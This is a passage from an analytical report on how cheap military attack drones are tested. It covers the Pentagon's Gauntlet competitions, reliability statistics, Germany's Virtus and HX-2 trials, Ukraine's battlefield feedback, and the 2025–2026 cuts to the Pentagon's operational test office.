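| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 entries reached 15 km |
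| Planned purchase | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

The long-distance results improved greatly but are hard to compare. In the first Gauntlet, officials may have counted models, since 24 percent of 25 is exactly six, or individual aircraft. In the second, they counted models, so a model that reached 15 kilometers once and crashed on every other attempt could still be among the 11.

The companies in the second Gauntlet had also passed a qualifying round. *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) reports that 49 companies competed over 12 days in June at Camp Grayling, Michigan, and 19 advanced. The rules excluded long-range drones that could not fly at least 10 kilometers there. The improvement therefore came partly from removing weak entries before soldiers flew them, and presumably also from better drones.

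The Gauntlets are good at finding drones that ordinary troops cannot use. In the first Gauntlet, some companies' hardware could do the mission, but they did poorly because of confusing controls or weak training materials. An engineering test with an expert pilot could have missed these problems. The pine trees at Fort Benning also weakened radio signals and exposed poor communication links, although nobody had planned this as a test. Skycutter's drone trailed a fiber-optic cable, so it did not depend on a radio link.

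Officials described the first leaderboard as a "snapshot" of performance in particular missions, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The second leaderboard supports this description. Its top performers included only three of the first Gauntlet's 11 winners, along with three companies that had not won a place the first time. Skycutter came fourth in long-range attack and did not make the top five in close-quarters fighting. Harder missions or redesigned drones could explain the changes, but a buyer should be wary of using a high rank in one competition to predict performance elsewhere.

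Realistic jamming is difficult to arrange in the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who represented the program's test organization at an industry meeting, explained that ranges need permission for transmissions that could disrupt other users. The aviation and communications regulators are slow to grant it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Burkardt also said the program was happy to get a "60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. That is reasonable when buying a first batch of drones for training, but troops may need the remaining problems solved before they take the drones to war.

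### What 81 sorties can prove

The second Gauntlet's 1,858 sorties averaged about 81 per entry. If a drone completed all 81 without a failure, the formula for failure-free trials would support a reliability of

0.1^(1/81) ≈ 0.972

or about 97 percent at 90 percent confidence. Four failures in 81 would reduce this to about 90 percent. Neros says it entered the same model in both parts of the competition, so its drone may have flown about 160 times. Without a failure, that would support about 98.6 percent.

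These calculations are generous because they count every sortie as a test of the whole weapon. Some flights may have tested only navigation, and a flight with a training payload does not test whether a live warhead would explode. If only half of the 81 sorties ended in an attack, and all of those attacks succeeded, the record would support a claim of about 94 percent reliability.

*Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range part of the competition, as saying that its drones "proved their operational reliability". The company could have good evidence for this claim, because 81 sorties are plenty for choosing an expendable weapon.

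But 81 sorties without a mistaken attack would rule out only error rates above about 2.8 percent. The Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial, and at that rate, launching them all would lead to about 224 mistaken attacks. The true rate could be far lower, but the Gauntlet is too small to establish it.

Adding flights for the winners would be fairly cheap. Perennial's drone has flown 81 sorties and would need 149 more to reach the 230 that would support 99 percent reliability. Even if every flight destroyed a drone, the added flights would use less than 2 percent of Perennial's order. The Pentagon could run the Gauntlet to decide which models to buy, then spend more time testing those few.

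The delivered drone may also differ from the one that competed. Companies had up to five months to complete their orders without a late penalty, and Burkardt said requirements were changing about every 45 days. A company that issued a new version at that pace could deliver a drone three versions newer than the one the soldiers flew.

For Gauntlet 2.5, a later competition planned for October 2026, officials sought reusable drones that drop bombs. They expect a "higher degree of reliability" from these than from one-way drones, according to documents described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*. Each bomber should fly at least 30 missions before being lost, and preferably 150.

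It makes economic sense to accept a higher chance of mission failure in a one-way drone than in a reusable bomber, because the one-way drone has no later missions to lose. At the maximum price of $20,000, a bomber that lasts 30 missions costs about $667 per mission, excluding its bombs and crew. If it lasts only three, it costs about $6,667 per mission, more than the $4,500 price of a long-range one-way drone.

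### Wrong targets in the Gauntlets

The rules for the second Gauntlet required troops in the long-range scenarios to "correctly identify and track enemy assets" before attacking, so a company could presumably have lost points for a wrong identification. But the rules listed no penalty for attacking the wrong object and did not mention civilians. The government also kept its scoring calculations secret.

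Evaluators were to give heavy weight to deployment speed, mission tempo, strike accuracy and how much attention the drone needed from its operator. A team that took an extra minute to check whether a van was civilian would lose points for the delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would lose more points for hitting a civilian.

First place in the long-range competition was projected to bring an order for 8,000 drones and fifth place an order for 4,000, a difference of $18 million at $4,500 per drone, before payments for warheads. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to improve whatever the evaluators measure, and a much weaker one to spend money preventing mistakes that may never affect their rank.

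The program has given some thought to bystanders. Metz cited the risk of collateral damage as a reason not to send a large, heavily loaded drone into a room deep inside a building, and the second Gauntlet separated long-range attacks from close-quarters fighting. A smaller drone limits the damage from a mistake but does not make the mistake less likely.

Autonomous functions were optional, but the rules listed automatic target recognition, locking onto a target, and continuing a mission after losing the radio link among features that could help a drone do well. Neros's winning Archer AI can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, and Perennial credited its own system with "precise, autonomous engagement".

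The public rankings rate whole systems, so they do not separate the software's performance from the pilot's. A skilled pilot could correct a poor lock and earn a good score for a drone that would miss without help. The Gauntlet could supply part of the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires for guided drones, but the rules included no separate verification of targeting software.

Warheads received closer scrutiny. Before the second Gauntlet, each live payload needed either a waiver or approval from a joint weapons safety review. Software safety became more prominent in the third round. The documents listed on the *Drone Dominance* page of NSTXL, which manages applications to the competition, include a "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" and a guide to the data that companies need for safety approval.

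A future Gauntlet could test for common targeting mistakes without becoming much longer. Organizers could put ambulances, civilian vans and dummies with raised hands among the military targets, and disqualify a drone that attacked them too often. If the software made a mistake in 10 percent of such encounters, 40 independent encounters would have a 98.5 percent chance of revealing at least one mistake. They would have only a 4 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurred once in 1,000 encounters, so longer testing would still be needed.

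### Stark's Virtus and the German order

In October 2025, the German startup Stark took its Virtus attack drone to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that the company brought four drones and launched two, and both missed by a considerable distance. Virtus also failed twice in a German trial near Munster. One drone missed by more than 150 meters and crashed in woodland, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results*, which draws on the Financial Times.

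Four misses are poor evidence about the exact hit rate. A drone that hit 40 percent of the time, close to the rate of Jajcay's FPV team in Ukraine, would miss four times in a row about 13 percent of the time. The comparison with Helsing's HX-2, which hit on all 17 launches at Munster that month, is more informative. If the two drones had been equally likely to miss, there would have been a one in 171 chance that Virtus had both of the misses in the two drones' 19 flights there. A small trial can show which of two very different drones is better without establishing how reliable either one is.

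Germany nevertheless planned to buy both. The Financial Times reported contracts of about €300 million each for Stark, Helsing and Rheinmetall, an established arms company that had not taken part in the October trials. Germany then placed initial orders of €269 million each with Helsing and Stark, leaving out Rheinmetall, according to The Jerusalem Post. Options could bring the total to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, so unlike in the Gauntlets, the company with the worse trial results could receive the larger total.

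Stark argued that failure was part of development, saying, "We have crashed not once or twice, but hundreds of times." A spokesperson also told Militarnyi that the trials were experimental and that Stark had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya (*Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). The claim of successful missions is compatible with the reported misses, because a successful mission need not include hitting a target.

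Others in the industry defended Stark, including some of its competitors. A source in Britain's Ministry of Defence told Resilience Media that a company without failures was probably not innovating hard enough. Another source said established companies might have the same problems but fix them in private. But Nicholas Nelson, an investor at Archangel, thought people should be "a lot less forgiving" of poor performance in defense, where the stakes are higher than in other industries.

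Stark's defense is convincing as an argument for more testing. A company that crashes a drone hundreds of times on a range can find faults while nobody depends on it. The flight into the woods near Munster apparently hurt no one, but the same error over a town could have hurt people. A buyer can therefore tolerate crashes during development without tolerating them in service, but has good reason to check that the company has repaired the faults.

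Germany checked the Virtus and HX-2 loitering munitions again in 2026. Virtus completed a live-fire campaign called Hot Strike in late August, and the HX-2 completed its own in November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). A photograph in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) shows a Virtus flying low toward a Leopard 1 tank. Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the procurement office expected the first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year.

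Denmark has adopted the drone too. In early December, hartpunkt reported that a unit of the Danish intelligence regiment was the country's first to complete operator training on Virtus (*Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein*, 2026).

Ten months after its failures, Virtus had passed tests with live warheads, which supports Stark's claim that it could learn from those failures. Germany took a financial risk by ordering early, but it tested the drones again before giving them to its troops. This is a sensible way for a country that is not at war to combine speed with caution. The tests still have to include enough launches to show that the drones are as reliable as the troops need them to be, and an attack on a tank tests guidance and explosive power much better than it tests whether software can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

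### Ukraine's feedback from the front

Ukraine's defense ministry approves new drone models quickly, and units report faults directly to manufacturers, which redesign their drones and send new ones to the front. Units also earn points for hits they can confirm on video and exchange the points for more drones and other equipment. A manufacturer whose drones work well can therefore gain customers without waiting for a central test office to rank them.

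The first drones sent to the front may work poorly. Alex Kinash of Vermeer, a navigation company, told a 2025 conference that technology changes so fast that nothing works when it reaches the front, but that people adapt it rapidly in battle. Quantum Systems, a German company, had trouble with jamming, data links and pilot feedback when it first sent its Vector reconnaissance drone to Ukraine. It acknowledged the faults, fixed them and became one of the more successful foreign suppliers, according to Resilience Media.

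Speed is one of the system's greatest strengths. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had visited drone makers in Odesa, contrasted their two-week redesign cycle with the Pentagon's six months between Gauntlets. A maker that redesigns its drone every two weeks can try 13 versions between Gauntlets. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Metz and Owen West, then the Pentagon's senior adviser for drones, had told senators that winning American companies would also work with frontline testing units and improve their drones weekly or monthly.

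Combat also provides many more flights than any competition. If Ukraine uses 200,000 drones in a month, a model that makes up 1 percent of them flies 2,000 missions, more than all the entries in the second Gauntlet combined. Those missions involve real jammers, bad weather, tired pilots and an enemy that changes its defenses in response, a combination no American range can reproduce.

However, rapid redesign divides these flights among many versions. If a new version arrived every two weeks, a unit that flew the model 20 times a day would make 280 flights with each version. If none failed, those flights would support 99 percent reliability, but not 99.9 percent. Several units could support the higher figure by combining their records if they flew the same version and defined failure the same way.

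Learning in combat also has drawbacks. Resilience Media's Ukrainian military contacts said that troops have to choose between equipment they know works 80 percent of the time and something new that might be better. If the new equipment is worse, people can be killed. Suppose a proven drone hits on 80 percent of launches and an early version of its replacement hits on 50 percent (invented figures). The army would get 30 fewer hits from the first 100 launches of the replacement than from the same number of launches of the proven drone. If a later version reaches 85 percent, it takes another 600 launches to make up the difference. This can be worthwhile in a long war, but the soldiers who needed those 30 hits may not benefit.

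### What combat records leave out

The worst drone failures often leave the least evidence. If a drone loses its signal and crashes behind Russian lines, the Ukrainian maker cannot examine the wreck. Jamming, a loose wire and faulty software may all look the same to the pilot, whose screen goes blank. Engineers may fix the faults they can see, such as a failure to start on the bench, and misjudge those that occur in the last few seconds of flight.

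Rewarding units for confirmed hits makes the record even less complete. A crew has good reason to save and submit video of a burning tank, but reporting that a drone hit a farmer's truck earns it no points and might lead to an investigation. The defense ministry can therefore count hundreds of thousands of successful strikes a year without having a comparable count of mistakes.

Terminal guidance adds another bias, because it is most useful when the video link fails. Suppose an army makes 1,000 guided attacks. The video lasts until impact in 600 of them, and three of these hit the wrong target. In the other 400, the operator cannot correct a bad lock, and eight hit the wrong target. Even an honest analyst who watched every video would estimate the rate of mistaken attacks at 0.5 percent, less than half the true rate of 1.1 percent.

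The points may also affect which targets crews choose. An already disabled vehicle is easier to hit and film than a moving one. Most of the successful FPV strikes in Jajcay's record hit targets that other weapons had already struck, although he doesn't attribute this to rewards. Ukraine can reduce the problem by giving more points for the targets that matter most, but it still needs separate incentives for reporting failures and mistakes.

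Lessons from Ukraine may not apply to another army's version of the same drone. ntv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) reports that Virtus was already in use in Ukraine. Stark told Militarnyi that the Ukrainian system uses one drone to find the target and a separate munition to strike it, and that the company was adapting the German and British versions to each country's needs. A good record in Ukraine would therefore be incomplete evidence about a German Virtus that has to do more of these tasks itself.

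The surroundings matter even more for software that selects targets. On a road near the front where 99 of every 100 vehicles are military, a program that cannot distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones would select a civilian vehicle only 1 percent of the time. The same program would do so 50 percent of the time on a road where half the vehicles are civilian. An army that took the first figure as proof of good target recognition would be making a dangerous mistake.

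Better records would fill some of these gaps in the evidence. The rules for the second Gauntlet stated a preference for ground equipment that outputs mission video and flight data in real time, partly to help with testing. If an army saved these data automatically for every launch, along with the software version and the target the operator chose, it would not have to rely on crews to submit their successes. A second drone could film a sample of attacks in which the attacking drone was likely to lose its link. This would take crew time and some extra drones, but an army that already launches thousands of cheap drones a day can spare a few to record what the others hit.

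## Which US safeguards have been loosened, and whether low cost is the reason

Competition scores and combat records matter more when a buyer has few formal test results to compare them with. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut back several formal checks, some only for small drones and others for all weapons. If low cost were the reason, the cuts would apply mainly to cheap weapons, and officials would justify the cuts by saying that these weapons are easy to replace. Some of the cuts fit this description, but the largest do not.

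### The July 2025 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the drone memorandum on July 10, 2025. Reclassifying small drones as consumables removed the paperwork for losing one but did not in itself change how they are tested, whereas the exemption from airworthiness rules did change testing. The Department of Defense also exempted small drones, again with few exceptions, from "material release", the process by which a service confirms that new equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it to troops.

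Colonels and Navy captains may now buy small drones, test them and authorize their use. The drones can be commercial products, laboratory prototypes or built by troops, provided they comply with the law on foreign parts and stay off the department's main networks. Hegseth rescinded two policies, from 2021 and 2022, that had governed how small drones were bought and operated and how exceptions were granted. He also ordered small drones removed from the minimum training standards that apply to all the services, so each service decides what its own pilots must learn.

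A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank has to approve large orders "following testing", but the memorandum does not specify how much testing. A brigade that flew 20 drones without a failure could be 90 percent confident that the drones were at least about 89 percent reliable, but it would have almost no evidence about rare mistakes.

Twelve brigades that each flew 20 drones would together have 240 flights, enough to support a claim of 99 percent reliability. The Pentagon could combine such results through its Blue List, a catalog of approved drones and parts that is supposed to include test results, lessons from training and user ratings. Local testing could then produce more evidence than a single central trial. As with combat records, combining results works only if the brigades fly the same version and count failures the same way. A colonel who chose a drone may also judge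 it too leniently.

Keeping to one version will be difficult when engineers retrain models every night and a commander can quickly approve new software. The memorandum also proposes rating contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, with no mention of reliability. An executive who delayed an order for 12 days to fly 230 more drones could get a worse rating for it.

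Several limits remain. Colonels may test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal, and only in controlled environments and in coordination with the base commander. Weapons boards still review requests to arm a drone, and the memorandum does not waive Directive 3000.09. A brigade therefore cannot decide by itself to test an armed drone that picks its own targets. It can still look for targeting mistakes by running the same software on a drone without a warhead.

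Parts of the memorandum could increase testing. The services must budget for testing and training with small drones, so that units do not have to pay for them from their operating funds. They must also designate at least three national ranges with varied terrain.

### Cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, six weeks before the drone memorandum, Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. According to Military Times, the order reduced its staff from 94, including 82 civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within a week. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put the number of contractors affected at 100 to 200.

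The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its count of authorized civilian posts, including vacant ones, fell from 126 to 30 and then rose to 45, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Staffing recovered unevenly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the cyber program fell from ten posts to five and was back to nine by January 2026, while land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 posts to four and recovered only to five. The land team would probably examine many small drones, since soldiers and Marines are major users of them. Staff also reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, and jamming was the largest single cause of failure in Jajcay's record of FPV flights. The reorganization also closed the directorate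 that handled policy and emerging technologies, where one would expect expertise in testing AI.

DOT&E keeps an oversight list of programs. For each one, it approves the test plan, checks that the service carried out the tests, and evaluates the results. The list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the staff cuts to 3.8 after the partial recovery, without counting the loss of the contractors.

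GAO found that some programs left the list because testing had finished or because the services had canceled or merged them. In other cases, DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these decisions DOT&E would have made with its old staff.

Funding for operational testing would also shrink under the 2027 budget request. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document from the Defense Department (now using the name Department of War), lists $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027. Total funding for military research, development and testing would rise from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, so the share for operational test and evaluation would fall from 16 cents in every $100 to about three cents.

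GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. Staff told GAO's auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for new weapons, to avoid testing requirements. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

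GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with faults the old office would have caught, but it did not identify any case where this had happened. Such cases are hard to confirm when fewer people are looking for faults.

The public can also now see less of the office's work. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. An official justified the removal by saying foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable for future reports, but anyone who wanted the old ones had years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) found the files still on the department's website in mid-August, republished them, and argued that federal law requires public access.

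The 74 percent figure for the Predator's mission reliability came from an older report in the same series. Without such reports, outsiders will find it much harder to check a manufacturer's claims about a new drone against an independent result.

### Whether the office was redundant

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The department also argued that it was returning the office to the role Congress gave it and placing more trust in the services, which have their own testers.

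Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He considered its work valuable but burdensome.

William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, doubted that the services could replace DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Air Force's test center might find a fault but lack the influence to get it fixed, while Congress and the press pay attention when DOT&E reports one. A service that has promised a weapon by a certain date also has a reason to test it gently. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's former chief scientist, summarized what he saw as the motive: "No testers, no failures."

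Officials told CNN that DOT&E has no legal power to shut a program down. It can still delay one. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the military may build only a limited number of a weapon, often 10 percent of the planned total, until the office has reported to Congress. The defense secretary can then order full production even if the report is bad, as happened with the F-35.

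Testing can take years. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, opposes gutting the test office but includes examples that support the department's case. One is the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the Navy ordered in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019, and by 2024 the Navy had decided to get rid of it.

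The THAAD missile-defense system, also in Steckler's paper, is a better example for the critics. Its manufacturer blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. The tests revealed those problems before the system entered service, and THAAD now protects American forces in the Middle East.

The argument about savings is weaker than the one about delay. Steckler cites a RAND finding that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, but most of that pays for the tests themselves, and cutting the office that supervises them saves very little by comparison. A $300 million saving would be about half of one percent of the $54 billion that CSIS reports the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

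The department also has not shown how it calculated the figure. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the studies behind the cuts and the estimate in a letter of August 12, 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They wrote that the department had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had a role in the review. Congress had ordered an analysis of the effects, which the department had not supplied as of May.

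### The AI strategy and the new command

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase turns out badly, and operational risk is the danger to troops and their mission. Accepting more acquisition risk can reduce operational risk when troops would otherwise have nothing. But if the new weapon fails in combat because nobody tested it, the bad purchase itself endangers the troops and their mission.

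The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 applies the same reasoning to software. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy does not estimate either risk. An early version with a few errors could well be better than a late one for a program that sorts supply requests, but this is much less obvious for a drone that chooses targets.

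The strategy lists testing and certification, along with slow contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In his speech on the strategy, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

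Most of the testing duties in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so in principle the board could waive them, but the strategy leaves unclear whether it has that authority. The directive's own waiver covers only the senior review. If the board can waive the testing, a service could field a guided drone without the evidence the directive has required until now.

The strategy still calls for testing through continuous field experiments, with feedback from troops within days, and through better simulation. The experiments could find common faults faster than a formal test at the end of development, but they are less suited to finding rare ones, for the same reasons that the Gauntlets are.

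The Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone programs together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. A November 30 memorandum sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The planning team is to discuss "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of December. These could let the command buy equipment much as the Army or Navy does. If Congress does not pass a law, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers.

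Owen West, who leads the planning team, was also the named contact for the July 2025 drone memorandum. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on each exchange of weapons than the United States does. Taken seriously, this goal would give the command a good reason to test for hits but not for mistaken attacks, because the cost exchange doesn't count the harm those attacks do. If the command both buys drones and reports how well they work, an outside check on its results will also be more valuable.

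### Which changes follow from low cost

| Change | What it covers | Main reason officials gave | Role of low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones become consumables | Small drones | They should be cheap and quickly replaced | Direct |
| Exemption from airworthiness and material release | Small drones | They resemble munitions | Direct, but the limit is weight |
| Colonels may buy and test | Small drones | Speed and less bureaucracy | Indirect |
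| Software updates within hours | Small drones | The technology changes quickly | Indirect |
| Smaller test office | Weapons of all prices | Redundancy, delay and savings | None stated |
| Board that can waive testing rules | Military AI of all kinds | Competition with rivals | None stated |
| Public test reports withdrawn | Weapons of all prices | Security | None stated |

Expendability is an explicit reason for the first two changes, but the Pentagon still used weight to decide which drones are exempt. LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, is too heavy, while the Skydio scout drone qualifies even though it costs more than a Shahed.

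Weight is a sensible basis for an airworthiness rule because it affects how much damage a crash can do. The memorandum also directs the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to consider revising the size classes, particularly Group 3, which runs from 56 to 1,319 pounds. A revision that moved heavier aircraft into the exempt classes would weaken the case for the exemption, because at the same speed a 1,319-pound aircraft hits the ground with 24 times the energy of a 55-pound one, regardless of price.

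Low cost is a less direct reason for the changes made for speed. If a colonel buys 100 drones at $2,300 each and they turn out to be useless, the Pentagon has lost $230,000. The same mistake with $1 million missiles would cost $100 million, and a defense secretary would be very unlikely to leave that decision to a colonel. Officials wanted speed, but they could let so many people make quick decisions because each mistake would lose relatively little money.

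Ukraine's experience supports this explanation. Steckler reports that Ukraine took one to two years to approve uncrewed systems before 2022 and has since cut that to as little as two weeks. It did so mainly because it was fighting for survival, but also because drones were so cheap and plentiful that troops lost little by abandoning a bad model. Asked about the risk of technology failing at the front, a soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

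That is a good policy for wasted drones, but a mistaken attack may kill somebody before the soldier learns of it. Steckler limits the argument to cheap, human-operated drones and thinks tolerance for unreliability is lower for fully autonomous systems because the stakes are higher.

The cuts to the test office are much harder to explain by low cost. One weapon that lost operational testing was the Army's new XM7 rifle. DOT&E had found that the rifle, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. A soldier depends on the same rifle every day and cannot replace it during a firefight, so the argument from expendability does not apply.

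Other weapons that left the list were among the military's most expensive. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) names several space and missile-defense programs, including missile-warning satellites and an upgraded early-warning radar. DOT&E also removed the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bunker-busting bomb, but that did not loosen a safeguard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, DOT&E ended its oversight after the Air Force dropped 14 of the bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and they worked as intended.

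One reported motive for the cuts concerns an expensive weapon. In May 2025 DOT&E planned to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defense project, officially estimated at $175 billion over three years. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that this plan had at least partly triggered the cuts. Officials feared that the office's involvement would slow the project and raise its cost, and took their concerns to the White House.

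The department's chief spokesman denied this, telling CNN that the decision had nothing to do with Golden Dome. When Senator Mark Kelly asked about it, Hegseth said the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome" and blamed years of unnecessary delay, according to Defense Daily. Albon's sources were anonymous, so the link to Golden Dome remains unproven. But both explanations involve impatience with testing in general rather than cheap drones.

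On this evidence, low cost is the reason for exempting small drones from aircraft rules, and it made the faster buying rules easier to accept. The desire for speed and a belief that the test office was redundant better explain the broader cuts. Both sets of changes apply to a small autonomous drone. Persuading the Pentagon that cheap weapons can still do serious harm might lead it to reconsider the exemptions, but would not address its reasons for shrinking the test office.

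### Whether small drones ever had independent tests

Small drones may have lost little testing when DOT&E shrank, because the office probably examined few of them before. The law requires it to oversee programs above a certain cost and any others that the defense secretary designates as major. It can also choose to oversee other programs.

The cost threshold for independent testing applies to a whole program, so a cheap weapon can still meet it if the military buys enough of them. At $2,300 each, 300,000 drones would cost $690 million. But the Pentagon is spreading its purchases over many models and companies, so each model's program may be too small to meet the threshold. A cheaper model is therefore more likely to go without independent testing.

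DOT&E tested the Predator drone in the 1990s, and the table of contents of its 2024 annual report lists a chapter on the Army's Air Launched Effects, a family of drones meant to launch from other aircraft. Neither example shows that the office regularly examined quadcopters costing a few thousand dollars.

The Switchblade shows that expendable drones were receiving limited testing well before 2025. Steckler attributes its poor performance in Ukraine to limits in its initial testing, which left it unprepared for Russian jamming. The United States still chose the Switchblade 600 for Replicator. By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems, mostly Switchblades, instead of the planned thousands.

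Both sides can cite this history. The drone shortage Hegseth complained about was real, and officials who worked on Replicator blamed much of it on bureaucratic obstacles. But the Switchblade, which reached troops quickly by Pentagon standards, performed badly in the conditions that mattered most. More realistic tests under jamming might have revealed the weakness before anyone depended on the weapon.

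Since 2025, small drones have mainly lost the prospect of better scrutiny. As they gain targeting software, DOT&E has more reason to put them on its oversight list, and Directive 3000.09 already gives it a role in deciding how much retesting a changed weapon needs. But with 45 civilian posts, DOT&E is less likely to take on extra work.

### Efforts to restore or modernize testing

The strongest opposition in Congress to loosening safeguards is the draft 2027 defense bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026. The bill would require by law a review process, testing criteria and an incident repository, and the Barrier Removal Board could not override these requirements.

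The draft would also require a way for people to intervene in or stop an attack, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. The records could help investigators learn what a drone was trying to hit, if they survived. A one-way drone would have to transmit them before it exploded, which is difficult under jamming.

DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The draft could give cheap autonomous drones the independent scrutiny that most of them have probably never had. But if the duty covered all 79 models that the Drone Dominance program was evaluating in mid-2026, DOT&E's oversight list would grow by 46 percent, while the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

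In its draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and recommends a robotics command much like the one Hegseth later announced. The text closely follows a Democratic bill, but the Republican majority accepted it, so the testing rules have some support in both parties.

In July the provisions were still a committee draft. To become law, they must survive a vote of the full Senate, negotiations with the House and the president's decision. Negotiators dropped the House's price caps on uncrewed jets in 2023. Congress has also struggled to enforce its wishes on testing. The 2026 defense act required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, but the next request was for a third of the previous year's budget.

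Outside Congress, Steckler makes the most detailed case for reform. He is a former Army aviation officer who wants the military to adopt autonomous drones faster, and he accepts that the right amount of testing depends on the system. A new fighter jet may need years of evaluation, while troops can test a cheap drone in the field and its makers can update it quickly. But he says testing matters "no matter the cost" if soldiers rely on a system in combat.

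Steckler recommends that the Pentagon modernize testing and oversight instead of eliminating them. He wants it to fund red teams, which look for weaknesses as an enemy would, and better test sites, and to set clear minimum requirements for new systems. He also argues that gutting the test office could slow adoption, because troops will not use weapons they do not trust. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

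A War on the Rocks review of the Barrier Removal Board's work similarly concluded that many of the rules the board eliminated were long overdue for removal, but that the department still needs to be able to evaluate AI systems before it deploys them.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had already described how testing could help the Pentagon move faster. It compared the department's policies with those of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. Faults are usually cheaper to repair in an early prototype than after a factory has made thousands of copies. GAO made 13 recommendations for bringing this approach into weapons programs. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had not acted on any by August 2026.

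## Law, ethics and the acceptable rate of mistaken attacks

Congress and the Pentagon can rewrite American testing rules, but they cannot exempt a cheap weapon from the law of war. That law has no separate standard for cheap weapons and sets no figure for how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Whether a $1,000 drone may make more mistakes than a $1 million missile therefore depends on more general duties.

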